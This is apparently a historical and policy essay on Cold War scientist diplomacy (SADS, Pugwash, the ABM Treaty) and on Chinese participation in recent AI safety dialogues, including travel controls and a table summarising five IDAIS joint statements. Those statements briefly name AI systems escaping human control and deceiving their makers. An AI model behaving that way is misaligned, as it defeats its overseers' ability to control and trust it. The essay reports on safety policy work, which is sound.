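SADS, the small bilateral group that Szilard had proposed, first met after the Moscow conference of 1960, but setting it up properly took several more years. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, a guide to the American committee's papers, Richard Leghorn and then Donald Brennan led the effort in 1961 and 1962. In 1963 Paul Doty of Harvard became chairman and the Ford Foundation provided money. Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, secured Soviet cooperation.

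The new committee first met the Soviets in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964. The meeting lasted about two weeks, was entirely off the record, and had anti-missile systems on its agenda. SADS meetings were much smaller than Pugwash conferences, with fewer than 20 people, and the participants did not have to agree on a public statement. Some of the same people came back each time, so they could continue an argument from one meeting to the next.

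The talks were less regular than this suggests. The guide dates a second bilateral meeting, in Moscow, to 29 March 1965, but this is probably a mistake, because it also lists a memo of that date about preparing for the trip and a preparatory meeting in late April. When Doty next led a full American delegation to Moscow, in December 1967, he regretted that the two sides had not been able to keep in close contact for three years. In the meantime they had met at Pugwash conferences and on private visits. The group met again in October 1969, September 1970 and July 1972.

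### Rejection in 1964

Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had directed the Pentagon's advanced research agency, argued against ABMs at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, where he and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. The Soviet delegates opposed a ban. Millionshchikov later admitted that they had not thought it necessary to analyse the idea.

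The Americans came to Udaipur to persuade the Soviets of an argument they had already worked out, not to develop a policy with them. Evangelista, who reconstructed the episode in *Unarmed Forces*, found that sources differ on Millionshchikov's views. He concluded that Millionshchikov was deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after several informal meetings. Two American scientists who had talked to Millionshchikov before and after these meetings thought that they had changed his view. This is fairly good evidence that one important delegate changed his view, although it comes from the people who had been trying to persuade him.

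Even if Millionshchikov had changed his mind, Soviet policy did not change soon afterwards. In February 1967 Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, publicly defended ABMs in London as weapons that saved lives. In June he met President Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, and rejected the case against ABMs made there by McNamara, the defence secretary.

Soviet opinion was no longer uniform. Evangelista reports that at a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting ABMs while a military official in the same delegation opposed limits. The political leadership learned of the disagreement. The directives of the late 1950s had been meant to prevent such public disagreement.

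### Three days in Moscow, December 1967

SADS met at the House of Scientists in Moscow from 28 to 30 December 1967. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* is a confidential record of what people said there, written for the group's own use. It is better evidence than later memoirs because it was written before anyone knew there would be a treaty.

Seven Americans came, including Doty, Ruina, Wiesner and Henry Kissinger, a Harvard professor and White House consultant who later oversaw the official negotiations. Doty said that the group's views on the strategic balance were close to the administration's and that it had good contacts in the government. But he added that he and his colleagues would speak as individuals and say, when necessary, how their opinions differed from official ones.

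The Americans had prepared with officials. *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) describes a briefing on 5 December by people from the State Department, the disarmament agency and other offices. Most of the group thought the best result would be to get Moscow to start the official talks Washington had already proposed. The notes also contain points for the Americans to make, including that the United States was developing multiple-warhead missiles because it was uncertain about Soviet defences. They suggest asking about a Soviet missile designed to fly into orbit, which looked suited to a first strike on American airfields. In Moscow, George Rathjens, a defence analyst, made the point about warheads and asked about the orbital missile in much the same terms.

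This was closer to a Soviet briefing than the Americans' talk of taking part as individuals implies, but the Americans could ignore what they were told. Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, had advised them to stop using the word "freeze", but Wiesner's discussion paper for the meeting still used it. Wiesner also told the Soviets that he had publicly opposed his government's decision to deploy ABMs. No Soviet participant said anything similar about Moscow's policy.

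Ten Soviets sat at the table, and others observed silently from the back. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* identifies the observers. They included Colonel General Anatoly Gryzlov, who was responsible for arms control on the General Staff, as well as a KGB colonel, a foreign ministry official and a deputy chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised weapons development.

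The Americans listed one of the speakers, Aleksandr Shchukin, as an academician from an institute in Leningrad, but he was also a lieutenant general and a deputy chief of the same commission. He defended ABMs more persistently than anyone else. He said that seeking better defences was perfectly moral, denied that they had caused the Americans to develop multiple warheads, and called a thin defence a cobweb that would stop nothing. Shchukin later joined the Soviet delegation that negotiated the treaty. The Americans who argued with him may have had more direct access to Soviet policy than they knew.

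Artsimovich, one of von Hippel's two converts, said little about ABMs. When Doty asked whether missile defences would block reductions in other weapons, he answered that the Soviets did not distinguish thin defences from thick ones, and that whoever had invented the distinction should have given it more thought. He spoke with much more feeling about Vietnam and the American computers that Soviet scientists needed. He may have been more open on other occasions, as he had been with Brennan in 1962, but he did not argue for limits in this meeting.

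### What Millionshchikov said

Millionshchikov's remarks are harder to interpret. He recalled Ruina's 1964 proposal and said that the Soviets could not have put a ban on defences alone "to our own public let alone to ourselves", because memories of the Second World War were too vivid. In his account, it was the Americans who had changed their minds, and he was pleased that they now wanted to discuss offensive and defensive weapons together.

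But Millionshchikov had also proposed the wording of the agenda, which included "ways of reducing anti-ballistic missile systems and keeping them thin". Wiesner, surprised, asked whether he really meant to discuss how to keep ABMs thin. Millionshchikov said yes, although in 1964 the Soviet side had refused even to examine limits on defence.

With a general and a KGB colonel behind him, he had good reason to present this change as the Americans' own. Or he may still have believed what he said in 1964 and thought limits acceptable only as part of a wider agreement. The record fits both readings. Either way, he had moved further than Kosygin had been willing to go that summer.

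Wiesner suggested that both sides write to their governments and recommend talks, but Millionshchikov would not promise to take the matter further. He replied that if he recommended this to a leader he would be "examined as if he were a student", and he did not want to face questions he could not answer. He said further study might later justify proposals. Soviet leaders probably heard about the discussion without him, since several of the men at the back of the room presumably had to report on it.

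The two chairmen afterwards agreed on eleven questions for further study. The first was whether the two countries could find acceptable limits on ABMs. Another was whether each could restrict itself to weapons for retaliation, the central idea of the American case. This committed nobody to an answer, but it put the American way of thinking into a document that Millionshchikov had helped to revise.

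The clearest admission by a Soviet delegate that an American had changed his mind concerned nuclear inspections, not missile defence. Emelyanov said he had originally doubted whether the International Atomic Energy Agency should inspect countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and that Wiesner and others had helped him overcome his doubts. By the time he said this, both governments supported such inspections, so it was a safe admission to make.

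### The missing step to the leadership

Moscow agreed to official talks in June 1968. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed them until November 1969. The 1972 treaty allowed each country two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The two governments reduced this to one site each in 1974. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

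Many historians accept that American scientists convinced some of their Soviet colleagues, but it is much harder to show that those colleagues then convinced the leadership. Evangelista shows that they had the opportunity, because scientists at Pugwash, or their superiors in the Academy, knew Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, as well as Kosygin and members of the commission that dealt with arms control. Keldysh, the Academy's president, argued for a strategy of deterrence at an important meeting about offensive missiles. But Evangelista found very little evidence that any scientist had appealed directly to the leaders about ABMs.

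Soviet leaders kept most of the advice they received secret, so the lack of documents does not show that nobody gave such advice, but the case therefore rests mainly on access and timing. Evangelista also points out that Soviet officials came to use the strategic argument against ABMs, both in public and in private talks with the Americans. They may have believed it, but they may equally have found it useful to explain their position in terms the Americans already accepted.

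The German political scientist Bernd Kubbig, who had published an archival report on Pugwash and the ABM Treaty in 1996, makes a more modest claim. Using sources that nobody had studied systematically, Kubbig (1998) finds that the scientists acted as icebreakers during the Cold War, including the Vietnam years, and that Pugwash mattered historically as a forum for communication, but he also finds evidence of its limits. A forum can matter in this way without changing anyone's policy, and the Moscow record supports Kubbig's claim better than von Hippel's.

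The Soviet scientists themselves do seem to have absorbed the argument. Von Hippel (2013) writes in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* that after President Reagan proposed a new defence against missiles in March 1983, puzzled Soviet scientists asked American opponents of missile defence whether they had changed their minds. By then the Soviet scientists evidently believed that both groups opposed ABMs.

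### Cost, failure and the American system

Soviet leaders had other reasons to limit ABMs, including cost. At the briefing in December 1967, Kohler put Soviet defence spending at a tenth or more of national output. He thought Kosygin was conscious of the cost, but he was not at all sure that Brezhnev or the military were. Cost alone does not explain a treaty, because a government that finds a weapon too expensive can build less of it without one.

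The Soviet system was also disappointing. Its designers had not solved the problem of decoys and multiple warheads, and the government built only about half of the interceptors it had planned for Moscow. The leaders could have concluded from their own engineers' reports that ABMs would not work, in which case they gave up very little in 1972. Evangelista thinks considerable optimism about the technology remained in Moscow. If he is right, the leaders needed another reason to give it up, and the scientists' warnings become more important. The available evidence does not show which view prevailed.

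Technical failure as an explanation also overlaps with the American argument, because Ruina and Wiesner had always said both that ABMs would not stop a determined attacker and that building them would speed up the arms race. A Soviet leader who believed only the first claim could have signed the same treaty as one who believed both.

The timing suggests that the American programme mattered a good deal. McNamara announced in September 1967 that the United States would build a thin missile defence system, officially against China. Gromyko accepted talks in June 1968, within days of a Senate vote to keep funding it. In 1969 President Nixon redesigned the system to protect American missile bases. Soviet leaders had grounds to fear that American technology would overtake theirs, and a treaty could prevent that.

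The two governments' positions then reversed. By the end of 1970 Soviet negotiators were proposing a treaty on ABMs alone, much as Ruina had in 1964, while the Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles too. The Soviet government had clearly changed its mind since Millionshchikov said that such a proposal could not be put to the Soviet public. Fear of the American system could explain this change without any influence from Pugwash. But to fear that system, Soviet leaders had to accept that defences can threaten the other side, which Kosygin had denied in 1967. They may have learned this from their scientists, from McNamara at Glassboro, or from watching the Americans build their own defences.

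Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted an agreement that would improve relations with Washington, and ABMs were comparatively easy to give up. The scientists therefore most plausibly played a limited role. They probably helped to make the American argument familiar and respectable in Moscow when the leaders had other reasons to accept its conclusion. Nobody has shown that the leaders would have refused the treaty without them.

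### American minds and Pugwash statements

Soviet delegates had some influence on the Americans too. In his paper for the 1967 meeting, Wiesner noted that Americans had earlier proposed banning missile defences, whereas the Soviets had preferred to limit offensive and defensive weapons together. He then added that "we agree that this is the practical problem". Vladimir Khvostov, a historian who had advised the Soviet foreign ministry, immediately welcomed this as a change from Udaipur.

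This is a written acknowledgement, made at the time, that the Americans had moved to a Soviet position. Nobody has found an equally plain one from the Soviet side about ABMs. But the Americans also had reasons to change besides the Soviets' arguments. Their government was already willing to discuss both kinds of weapon, and once it had decided to build ABMs itself, its citizens could hardly go on asking Moscow for a ban. Wiesner also explained that in 1964 the Americans had only begun to assess how ABMs would affect the strategic balance.

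The Soviets had less success over Vietnam, which took up the whole second day and part of the third. Millionshchikov wanted both groups to tell their governments that the programme of the communist-led National Liberation Front was moderate and sensible. Doty promised to pass on the Soviet views. Several of the Americans already disliked the war, and they spent much of their time explaining why Johnson could not simply end it and asking Moscow to mediate.

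Pugwash's statements on Germany seem at first to be a better example of Soviet influence. In the early 1960s Moscow wanted the West to accept the division of Germany and to keep nuclear weapons away from the West Germans. Kraft (2020), in *Confronting the German Problem*, finds that Pugwash statements became sharply critical of the Western alliance, including West Germany, at the Dubrovnik conference in 1963. The criticism continued at Karlovy Vary in 1964.

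Kraft connects the change with the growing influence of European scientists, although she says that historians do not yet fully understand the link. In 1962 the West German Pugwash group complained that scientists from the smaller countries were marginal in discussions dominated by the Americans, the Soviets and the British. Since 1959 some of the Europeans had been meeting separately, usually in Geneva, in a group of ten to fifteen. Two wealthy Americans, Martin Kaplan and James Wise, paid for these meetings. At first only Western Europeans came, but scientists from Eastern Europe and non-aligned countries joined from 1961. Other Europeans began to join the Continuing Committee in 1962.

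The West German physicists Gerd Burkhardt and Werner Kliefoth, at least one of whom attended each Geneva meeting, were willing to discuss their country's division with East Germans. Their willingness was unusual, because the West German government was trying to isolate East Germany, and travel restrictions kept East German scientists out of conferences in NATO countries. West Europeans thus had their own reasons to criticise Western policy in Central Europe, without Soviet prompting.

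The leaders of Pugwash had also accepted part of the Soviet position early on. In 1975 Rotblat recalled that they had reluctantly called for "the recognition of the present frontiers and of a divided Germany", and had treated the East Germans as equals. This was a practical way to get both German states to take part, but it was also what Moscow wanted, and the Soviet members of the Committee would surely have objected to anything else.

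The statements of 1963 and 1964 were therefore useful to Moscow, but they are weak evidence that Soviet delegates changed anyone's mind. West Germany itself agreed to respect the existing frontiers in 1970, but that does not prove that Pugwash persuaded Bonn, just as the ABM Treaty does not prove that Pugwash persuaded Moscow.

### Papers that could settle the question

The most useful documents would be Soviet ones written between December 1967 and the end of 1970, when Moscow came to accept a treaty on ABMs alone. Millionshchikov presumably reported on the SADS meeting, as Topchiev had on earlier conferences, and Gryzlov and the KGB colonel probably wrote reports too. Researchers could compare these with the Soviet negotiators' instructions and the advice the leaders based them on. A memorandum from Millionshchikov or Keldysh that recommended limits because defences would provoke more warheads,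 followed by instructions that gave the same reason, would be strong evidence for von Hippel's claim. If the instructions mentioned only failed tests and the American programme, the claim would look much weaker.

American papers could help date Millionshchikov's change of mind. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences holds his cables to Doty and a folder on conversations that Brennan, Long and another American, Kaysen, had with him and Pavlichenko in April 1967. Notes from that spring would be especially valuable because they would show what Millionshchikov said about ABMs just after Kosygin defended them in London.

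## Who selects and instructs Chinese participants, from Pugwash to AI dialogues

China sent one scientist, Zhou Peiyuan, to the first Pugwash conference, and chose him much as Moscow chose its delegates. Zhou was a theoretical physicist at Peking University who also had a political career. He was again the only Chinese participant at Lac Beauport in 1958 and Baden in 1959, and he led a delegation to Moscow in 1960. Gordon Barrett, a historian of modern China, has traced these trips in the Chinese foreign ministry's archive. In his chapter for Kraft and Sachse, he writes that foreign relations officials selected Zhou, prepared him for the conferences and debriefed him afterwards.

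### Zhou Peiyuan's instructions

Barrett (2018), in *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences*, finds that senior Chinese Communist Party officials helped choose the Chinese scientists, shaped their message and set their objectives. The scientists were to win over foreign colleagues who might sympathise with China, and to show that China and the Soviet Union stood together. In 1960 they may also have had the task of opening a private channel to the incoming Kennedy administration.

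Barrett's later study, *Between Pugwash and the Party-State* (2022), describes the scientists as having a little more freedom. Officials expected them to act as agents of the state, but the scientists held the conversations abroad and reported on them at home, so they could influence both. It is hard to know how often Zhou did so. A review of Barrett's book, *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy*, says the book presents Zhou and his colleagues mainly as emissaries of the state. It adds that even meetings held for propaganda gave them real scientific contact, such as lectures on their own research.

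Zhou attended at least two Pugwash conferences before he joined the Communist Party in 1959. Officials had therefore chosen and prepared him when he was not yet a member. Party membership is a poor test of whether a Chinese participant has instructions, since non-members can have them too.

### Twenty-five years away

Officials in Beijing had turned against Pugwash before the Moscow conference opened. In September 1960 the party group in China's national scientific association sent the foreign affairs authorities an influential assessment. By then officials increasingly thought that Soviet, American and British interests dominated the conferences, and that China could influence other international bodies more easily. Zhou supported this view in writing in October. Barrett suspects he was following the political mood, since China was also starting to build its own bomb. Beijing sent the delegation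 to Moscow mainly to keep up the appearance of friendship with the Soviet Union, which mattered less as the two countries' quarrel became public.

The American organisers unknowingly made things worse with Beijing when they publicly distanced themselves from Cyrus Eaton. Beijing liked Eaton, who argued for engagement with China, and in 1962 a Chinese official was still citing their treatment of him as proof of "reactionary" American influence.

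No Chinese scientist attended another Pugwash conference until 1985. Western members tried to arrange meetings with Chinese scientists through private invitations instead. In 1965 Dorothy Hodgkin, an Oxford chemist who had just won the Nobel Prize, discussed a meeting in Ghana with the Chinese ambassador there, Huang Hua. She, Alexander Rich and Bernard Feld planned an informal gathering that Ghana's academy would host without using the Pugwash name. A coup in Ghana ended the plan in February 1966. Barrett thinks Beijing would have refused anyway, because officials would have recognised the organisers. The Americans also wanted to discuss Vietnam and the Chinese bomb, which were too political for Beijing.

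Zhou's correspondence with Hodgkin shows how little a private letter could achieve. In February 1977 Hodgkin, by then president of Pugwash, wrote to him personally to encourage China to attend that year's conference. Zhou replied that he could not go abroad that year because he was too busy repairing the damage that the Gang of Four, a recently defeated party faction, had done to education. His reply repeated themes from articles he had published in the Chinese press. According to Barrett, officials routinely handled all foreign correspondence with Zhou.

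Two years later Zhou was more direct in person. On 13 July 1979 he was having lunch in the canteen at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, when Martin Kaplan of Pugwash arrived for a meeting that Western colleagues had arranged to look accidental. Victor Weisskopf introduced them. Zhou took Kaplan aside, ostensibly to explain that he had no time to see him, and they talked for less than eight minutes. By Kaplan's account, Zhou said that a Chinese return would cause great difficulties for the host country and for Pugwash for the moment, but that China might soon come back to one of the large conferences. He advised against special meetings on a single political issue and said Western scientists should instead look for informal conversations at big physics conferences, preferably with only one other country involved.

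What Zhou said in the canteen was much more useful than his letters. In May he had rejected a proposal for wider unofficial talks because they would "divert our attention" from the conflict between Vietnam and Cambodia. Now he explained the political obstacle and suggested a way round it. Barrett takes the subterfuge as a sign that such contact was still risky for Zhou. But Kaplan's summary does not record Zhou disagreeing with any Chinese policy, and it cannot show whether someone in Beijing had approved the message.

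When China returned, at Campinas in Brazil in July 1985, the state had clearly chosen the group carefully. Zhou was by then a vice-chairman of China's national political advisory body. He brought Huang Zuqia, a physicist who had worked on the Chinese hydrogen bomb, and Zhu Shanqing, from an association with links to the party's foreign affairs department. The Chinese embassy sent an observer. Zhou gave a short speech for the thirtieth anniversary of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which Beijing had officially ignored in 1955. He mostly restated government policy, including China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first and its plan to cut the army by a million soldiers.

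China's return to Pugwash was part of a larger campaign before the United Nations' International Year of Peace in 1986. A month before the Campinas conference, China had founded an association for peace and disarmament with links to the State Council, the country's cabinet, and Zhou was its first president. Zhou himself had wanted to bring China back for years before his wishes and the government's coincided, and his daughter remembered his disappointment at missing Kaplan in Italy in June 1979. He joined the Pugwash Council and helped organise the 1991 conference in Beijing.

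Other scientific talks with China also went through institutions. In *Controlled Exchanges* (2019), the historian Zuoyue Wang describes how Wolfgang Panofsky, an American physicist who had held private arms control talks with Soviet scientists, sought similar talks with the Chinese in 1988. The president of the US National Academy of Sciences arranged them with Zhou Guangzhao, who headed the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A list of Chinese participants at a seminar of ISODARCO, the Italian Pugwash group's school on disarmament, includes people from the National Defense University, the foreign ministry, the Ministry of Nuclear Industry and a nuclear research institute. An official from the foreign ministry probably came with a position to defend, but it is much less clear that a research fellow did.

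### Three AI dialogues

The best-known meetings of Chinese and Western scientists on AI, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), have a Western organiser. FAR.AI, an American research group, developed the first one, held near Oxford in 2023, with Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk. According to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, Heide and McGurk then founded the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), which now hosts the dialogues. SAIF began as a project legally and financially under FAR.AI, and *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced that it had become an independent non-profit.

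Local partners help with individual meetings. SAIF's partner in Venice in 2024 was the Berggruen Institute, a private research institute based in Los Angeles. Its partner for the Shanghai meeting of 22 to 25 July 2025 was the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The Shanghai institute's dean is Andrew Yao, who also heads two units at Tsinghua University in Beijing and has won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. FAR.AI's list of signatories, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, shows that he signed the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice. He was already a regular participant when his institute became a host, and he may well have helped decide whom to invite to the Shanghai meeting.

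Much of the money comes from American philanthropy. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists a $300,000 grant for the dialogues in 2025 and a $150,000 grant in 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum* records a grant for SAIF's running costs from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large American funder that has long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI.

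The Chinese participants come from several kinds of institution. Besides Yao, they include Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the internet company Baidu who now teaches at Tsinghua, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor of public policy. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Zhipu, signed the Beijing statement in 2024. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research laboratory, helped host the Beijing meeting.

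Fu Ying is also the central Chinese figure in the track II talks on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which she founded. The talks began in October 2019 with support from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy. John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led the American side. Because the talks concern military uses of AI, they draw more on security specialists and former officials than on computer scientists. Each institution can bring its own people, an arrangement closer to that of SADS than to that of a conference where one committee invites everyone.

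Much less is public about Yale University's talks with the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The Academy is a large research body directly under the State Council, so its researchers, unlike Yale's professors, work for the state. It studies law and economics as well as international relations, and its researchers are more likely to know how China drafts regulations than how to train a model. The Academy may have authorised its participants to present an agreed view, or it may have let them attend as specialists.

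The Soviet side chose its own participants at Pugwash, but at IDAIS a foreign non-profit interested in extreme AI risks decides whom to invite, presumably with advice from its Chinese partners. The Chinese authorities can still stop someone from accepting, but that does not let them put forward a loyal substitute with no interest in the subject, as Moscow could at Pugwash.

### Permission to travel

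Chinese academics need permission for work trips abroad. In 2016 the party and the government issued guidance that exempted teaching and research staff from the strict limits on how often officials may travel and how long they may stay. The guidance let institutions arrange academic visits according to need but still required approval. Institutions in China also need official approval to host international conferences. These rules apply to chemists and historians as much as to people who discuss AI risk, so approval of a trip is not evidence of a political assignment.

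Controls on AI specialists have become much tighter since 2025, although most of what is known comes from journalists' unnamed sources. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* summarised a Wall Street Journal report that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province had warned leading AI researchers and executives to avoid the United States. The officials reportedly feared that the researchers and executives might reveal China's progress in AI, or that Washington might detain them to gain leverage in negotiations. The warnings were advice rather than a formal ban.

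In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading AI professionals at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval to travel abroad. Until then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*, some AI engineers had only had to report their travel plans. Senior researchers at public universities, nuclear scientists and heads of state-owned companies already faced travel restrictions. The government had not published guidance on which jobs the requirement covered. Bloomberg's sources said the authorities judged people by their importance to China's AI ambitions, not only by employer or rank.

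By late September, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed Beijing's permission to travel abroad, even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Fearing Technology Leaks, China Restricts Specialists from Leaving the Country* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of another Bloomberg report. Officials had reportedly become more worried about losing people and technology after the American company Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion. Beijing later ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

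The government has also published rules on travel abroad. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, regulations on overseas investment, in force since 1 July 2026, restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad in ways that would transfer prohibited technology. New State Council rules on leaving and entering the country took effect on 15 September. *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, says they allow exit bans on citizens who endanger the country's "industrial or technological security" or break its rules on importing and exporting technology. People who have engaged in illegal activities abroad can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return.

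RYT9's *China Tightens Travel Rules, Threatens to Bar Citizens from Leaving to Stop Technology Leaks*, a Thai report based on reporting by Japan's Kyodo news agency, adds that the commerce ministry and other bodies can order such exit bans, and that it is unclear how they will enforce the rules. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the authorities can define the offences vaguely and that outsiders will learn what the rules mean only from actual cases.

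The published rules do not mention dialogues on AI safety, and none of these reports names a scientist who missed one because of the restrictions. The controls are a response to the fear of losing technology and talent. Still, company employees seem likely to find it harder to attend a meeting in Oxford or Venice than they did in 2023 or 2024. University scientists have dealt with travel approval for longer and may notice less change. Meetings in China avoid the need for exit permits, and two of the four IDAIS meetings between 2023 and 2025 took place there, but organisers of such meetings depend on the Chinese authorities for permission to meet and for foreigners' visas.

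Travel controls may also affect what people say. A company founder whose family needs permission for a holiday has a reason to avoid annoying the officials who grant it, even if nobody gives him instructions. This is an inference from the rules and reports, and it is hard to test because a participant who keeps quiet out of caution looks the same as one who has nothing to add.

### Do Chinese participants hold their own views?

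Some Chinese participants expressed concern about extreme risks from AI when their government had said little about them. Ya-Qin Zhang signed a one-sentence statement of May 2023 from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A month earlier the party's Politburo had mentioned only in passing the need to guard against risks from advanced AI. In October 2023 Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan joined Western scientists in a paper that warned of losing control of autonomous AI systems and called for binding regulation. In July 2024 the party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety.

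It is implausible that these scientists were merely repeating an official line, because there was hardly an official line on extinction when they spoke. Zhang has even suggested that the scientists influenced governments. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, FAR.AI's announcement of the Venice meeting, quotes him as saying that governments, "including China", had used IDAIS statements as a reference for policy. He has an interest in thinking so, but a delegate who was only carrying out instructions would have had less reason to say so.

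However, none of this required the scientists to oppose their government. Warning that AI might escape human control does not criticise the party, which has its own reasons to want technology under control. The paper's call for regulation also suited a state that already regulated AI heavily. These scientists spoke early on a subject the government had left open to discussion. If one of them publicly opposed a settled policy, such as on the Chinese military's use of AI or on censorship of chatbots, that would be stronger evidence of independence.

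Selection can produce the same result without instructions. If the authorities stop letting people who embarrass them travel, foreigners will keep meeting those who have learned the limits. Those who remain may be entirely sincere. Zhou's career is a reason for caution here, because he backed the official case against Pugwash in 1960 and later worked to bring China back.

Advisory posts are ambiguous too. Xue Lan chairs a national expert committee on AI governance that the science ministry set up in 2019. He can use the post to pass on what he hears abroad, but it is also a position he could lose. Fu Ying spent decades as a diplomat and can defend a government position without a briefing. Western colleagues can expect her to explain official thinking well, but her career does not show that anyone tells her what to say now.

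Barrett could describe Zhou's preparation only because the foreign ministry later opened some of its files from those years. No published document shows Chinese officials giving directives to participants in an AI dialogue, but the Soviet directives also stayed secret for decades, so this is weak evidence that no such directives exist. Whether officials give directives probably depends on the subject of the meeting. They are more likely to have a fixed position on AI in nuclear command, which might come up at the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, than on how to test a model for deception, which scientists discussed in Shanghai. On such technical questions, Chinese scientists may be about as free as their Western colleagues, as long as they do not reveal their employers' secrets.

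### Western participants by the same test

Western participants in IDAIS attend without an exit permit, but some have government roles of their own. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and regular participant, chairs the international scientific report on AI safety, which the British government commissioned and about thirty countries support. If Xue Lan's committee post is a reason to ask whose views he is giving, so is Bengio's role, though neither position is enough to tell. Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at Toronto, has fewer such ties. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, which suggests that he had felt less free to do so as an employee.

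Other Western participants still work for AI companies. In July and October 2023, the Shaikh Group, a private mediation firm, arranged talks in Geneva between staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere and experts from Tsinghua and Chinese state-backed institutions. Company employees normally need their employer's agreement to attend such a meeting. They have signed confidentiality agreements, and many own shares in the company. An OpenAI researcher who thought her company should stop training larger models would have had good reason not to say so in front of competitors. Her employer could dismiss her, but it could not stop her from leaving the country or speaking as a private citizen afterwards.

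Former American officials face legal limits as well. Anyone who has held a security clearance must keep classified information secret for life, which matters in talks about military AI. American export law also restricts what technical information any participant may share with a Chinese colleague.

The organisers' funding has a subtler influence. Coefficient Giving supports SAIF because it takes catastrophic risk from AI seriously, and SAIF's staff would struggle to keep their jobs if they concluded the danger was imaginary. They naturally invite scientists who share the concern. Many Western computer scientists think these fears are exaggerated, so a Chinese participant who met only Hinton, Bengio and their colleagues would get a misleading idea of Western opinion. SAIF also has little reason to invite Chinese engineers who think catastrophic risk is a distraction.

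## What participants in AI dialogues with China can commit to

The five IDAIS meetings since 2023 have each ended with a joint statement, as the first Pugwash conference did. The signers can recommend a policy and press officials and their own employers to adopt it, but they cannot adopt it themselves. In the autumn of 2026, American and Chinese officials made promises about AI that the scientists at these meetings had no power to make.

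### Five statements

Four scientists convened the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS): Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell, who runs the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Nineteen people signed its statement, which appears in English and Chinese in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The next two statements were IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from Beijing, and its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from Venice. The Shanghai meeting followed in 2025. The latest meeting was at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, reprinted the London statement in full in *Guarding Against Large-Scale Harm to Society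 from AI-Driven Attacks* (2026).

| Meeting | Main danger | What the signers wanted from governments | What they wanted from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse, and AI escaping human control | Register powerful models, including open-source copies; monitor large data centres; be able to shut down a system and all its copies | Accept independent audits; share risk assessments; spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety |
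| Beijing, March 2024 | Systems that cross five "red lines" | Register large training runs; make access to global markets depend on meeting global standards, with an international audit | Show convincingly that a system will not cross the lines; spend a third on safety |
| Venice, September 2024 | Catastrophe from misuse or loss of control | Create an international body of safety authorities; agree on incident reporting and contingency plans; fund research on verification | Submit a "safety case" before deploying the most capable models; admit auditors |
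| Shanghai, July 2025 | Systems that deceive their makers | Agree on red lines that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards | Test models before release and monitor them afterwards; design them to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Small groups using AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks | Build national capacity to test models; agree on legally binding thresholds for delaying release; share warnings of misuse | Give defenders early access; check the identity of users; filter dangerous biology out of training data |

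The safety case in the Venice statement comes from other branches of engineering. A developer would have to give a quantitative argument that could convince the scientific community that its design was safe. Passing a set of tests would not be enough. The requirement would apply only above an "early-warning threshold", a level of ability at which a model might come close to crossing a red line.

The London signers wanted less from international institutions than their predecessors had. They asked each leading country to develop its own ability to test models, and they concentrated on attackers who threaten both the United States and China. They mentioned loss of control near the end, as one of the risks ahead. They also forecast that, on current trends, people with very few resources would obtain some of a state's cyberattack capabilities within a year.

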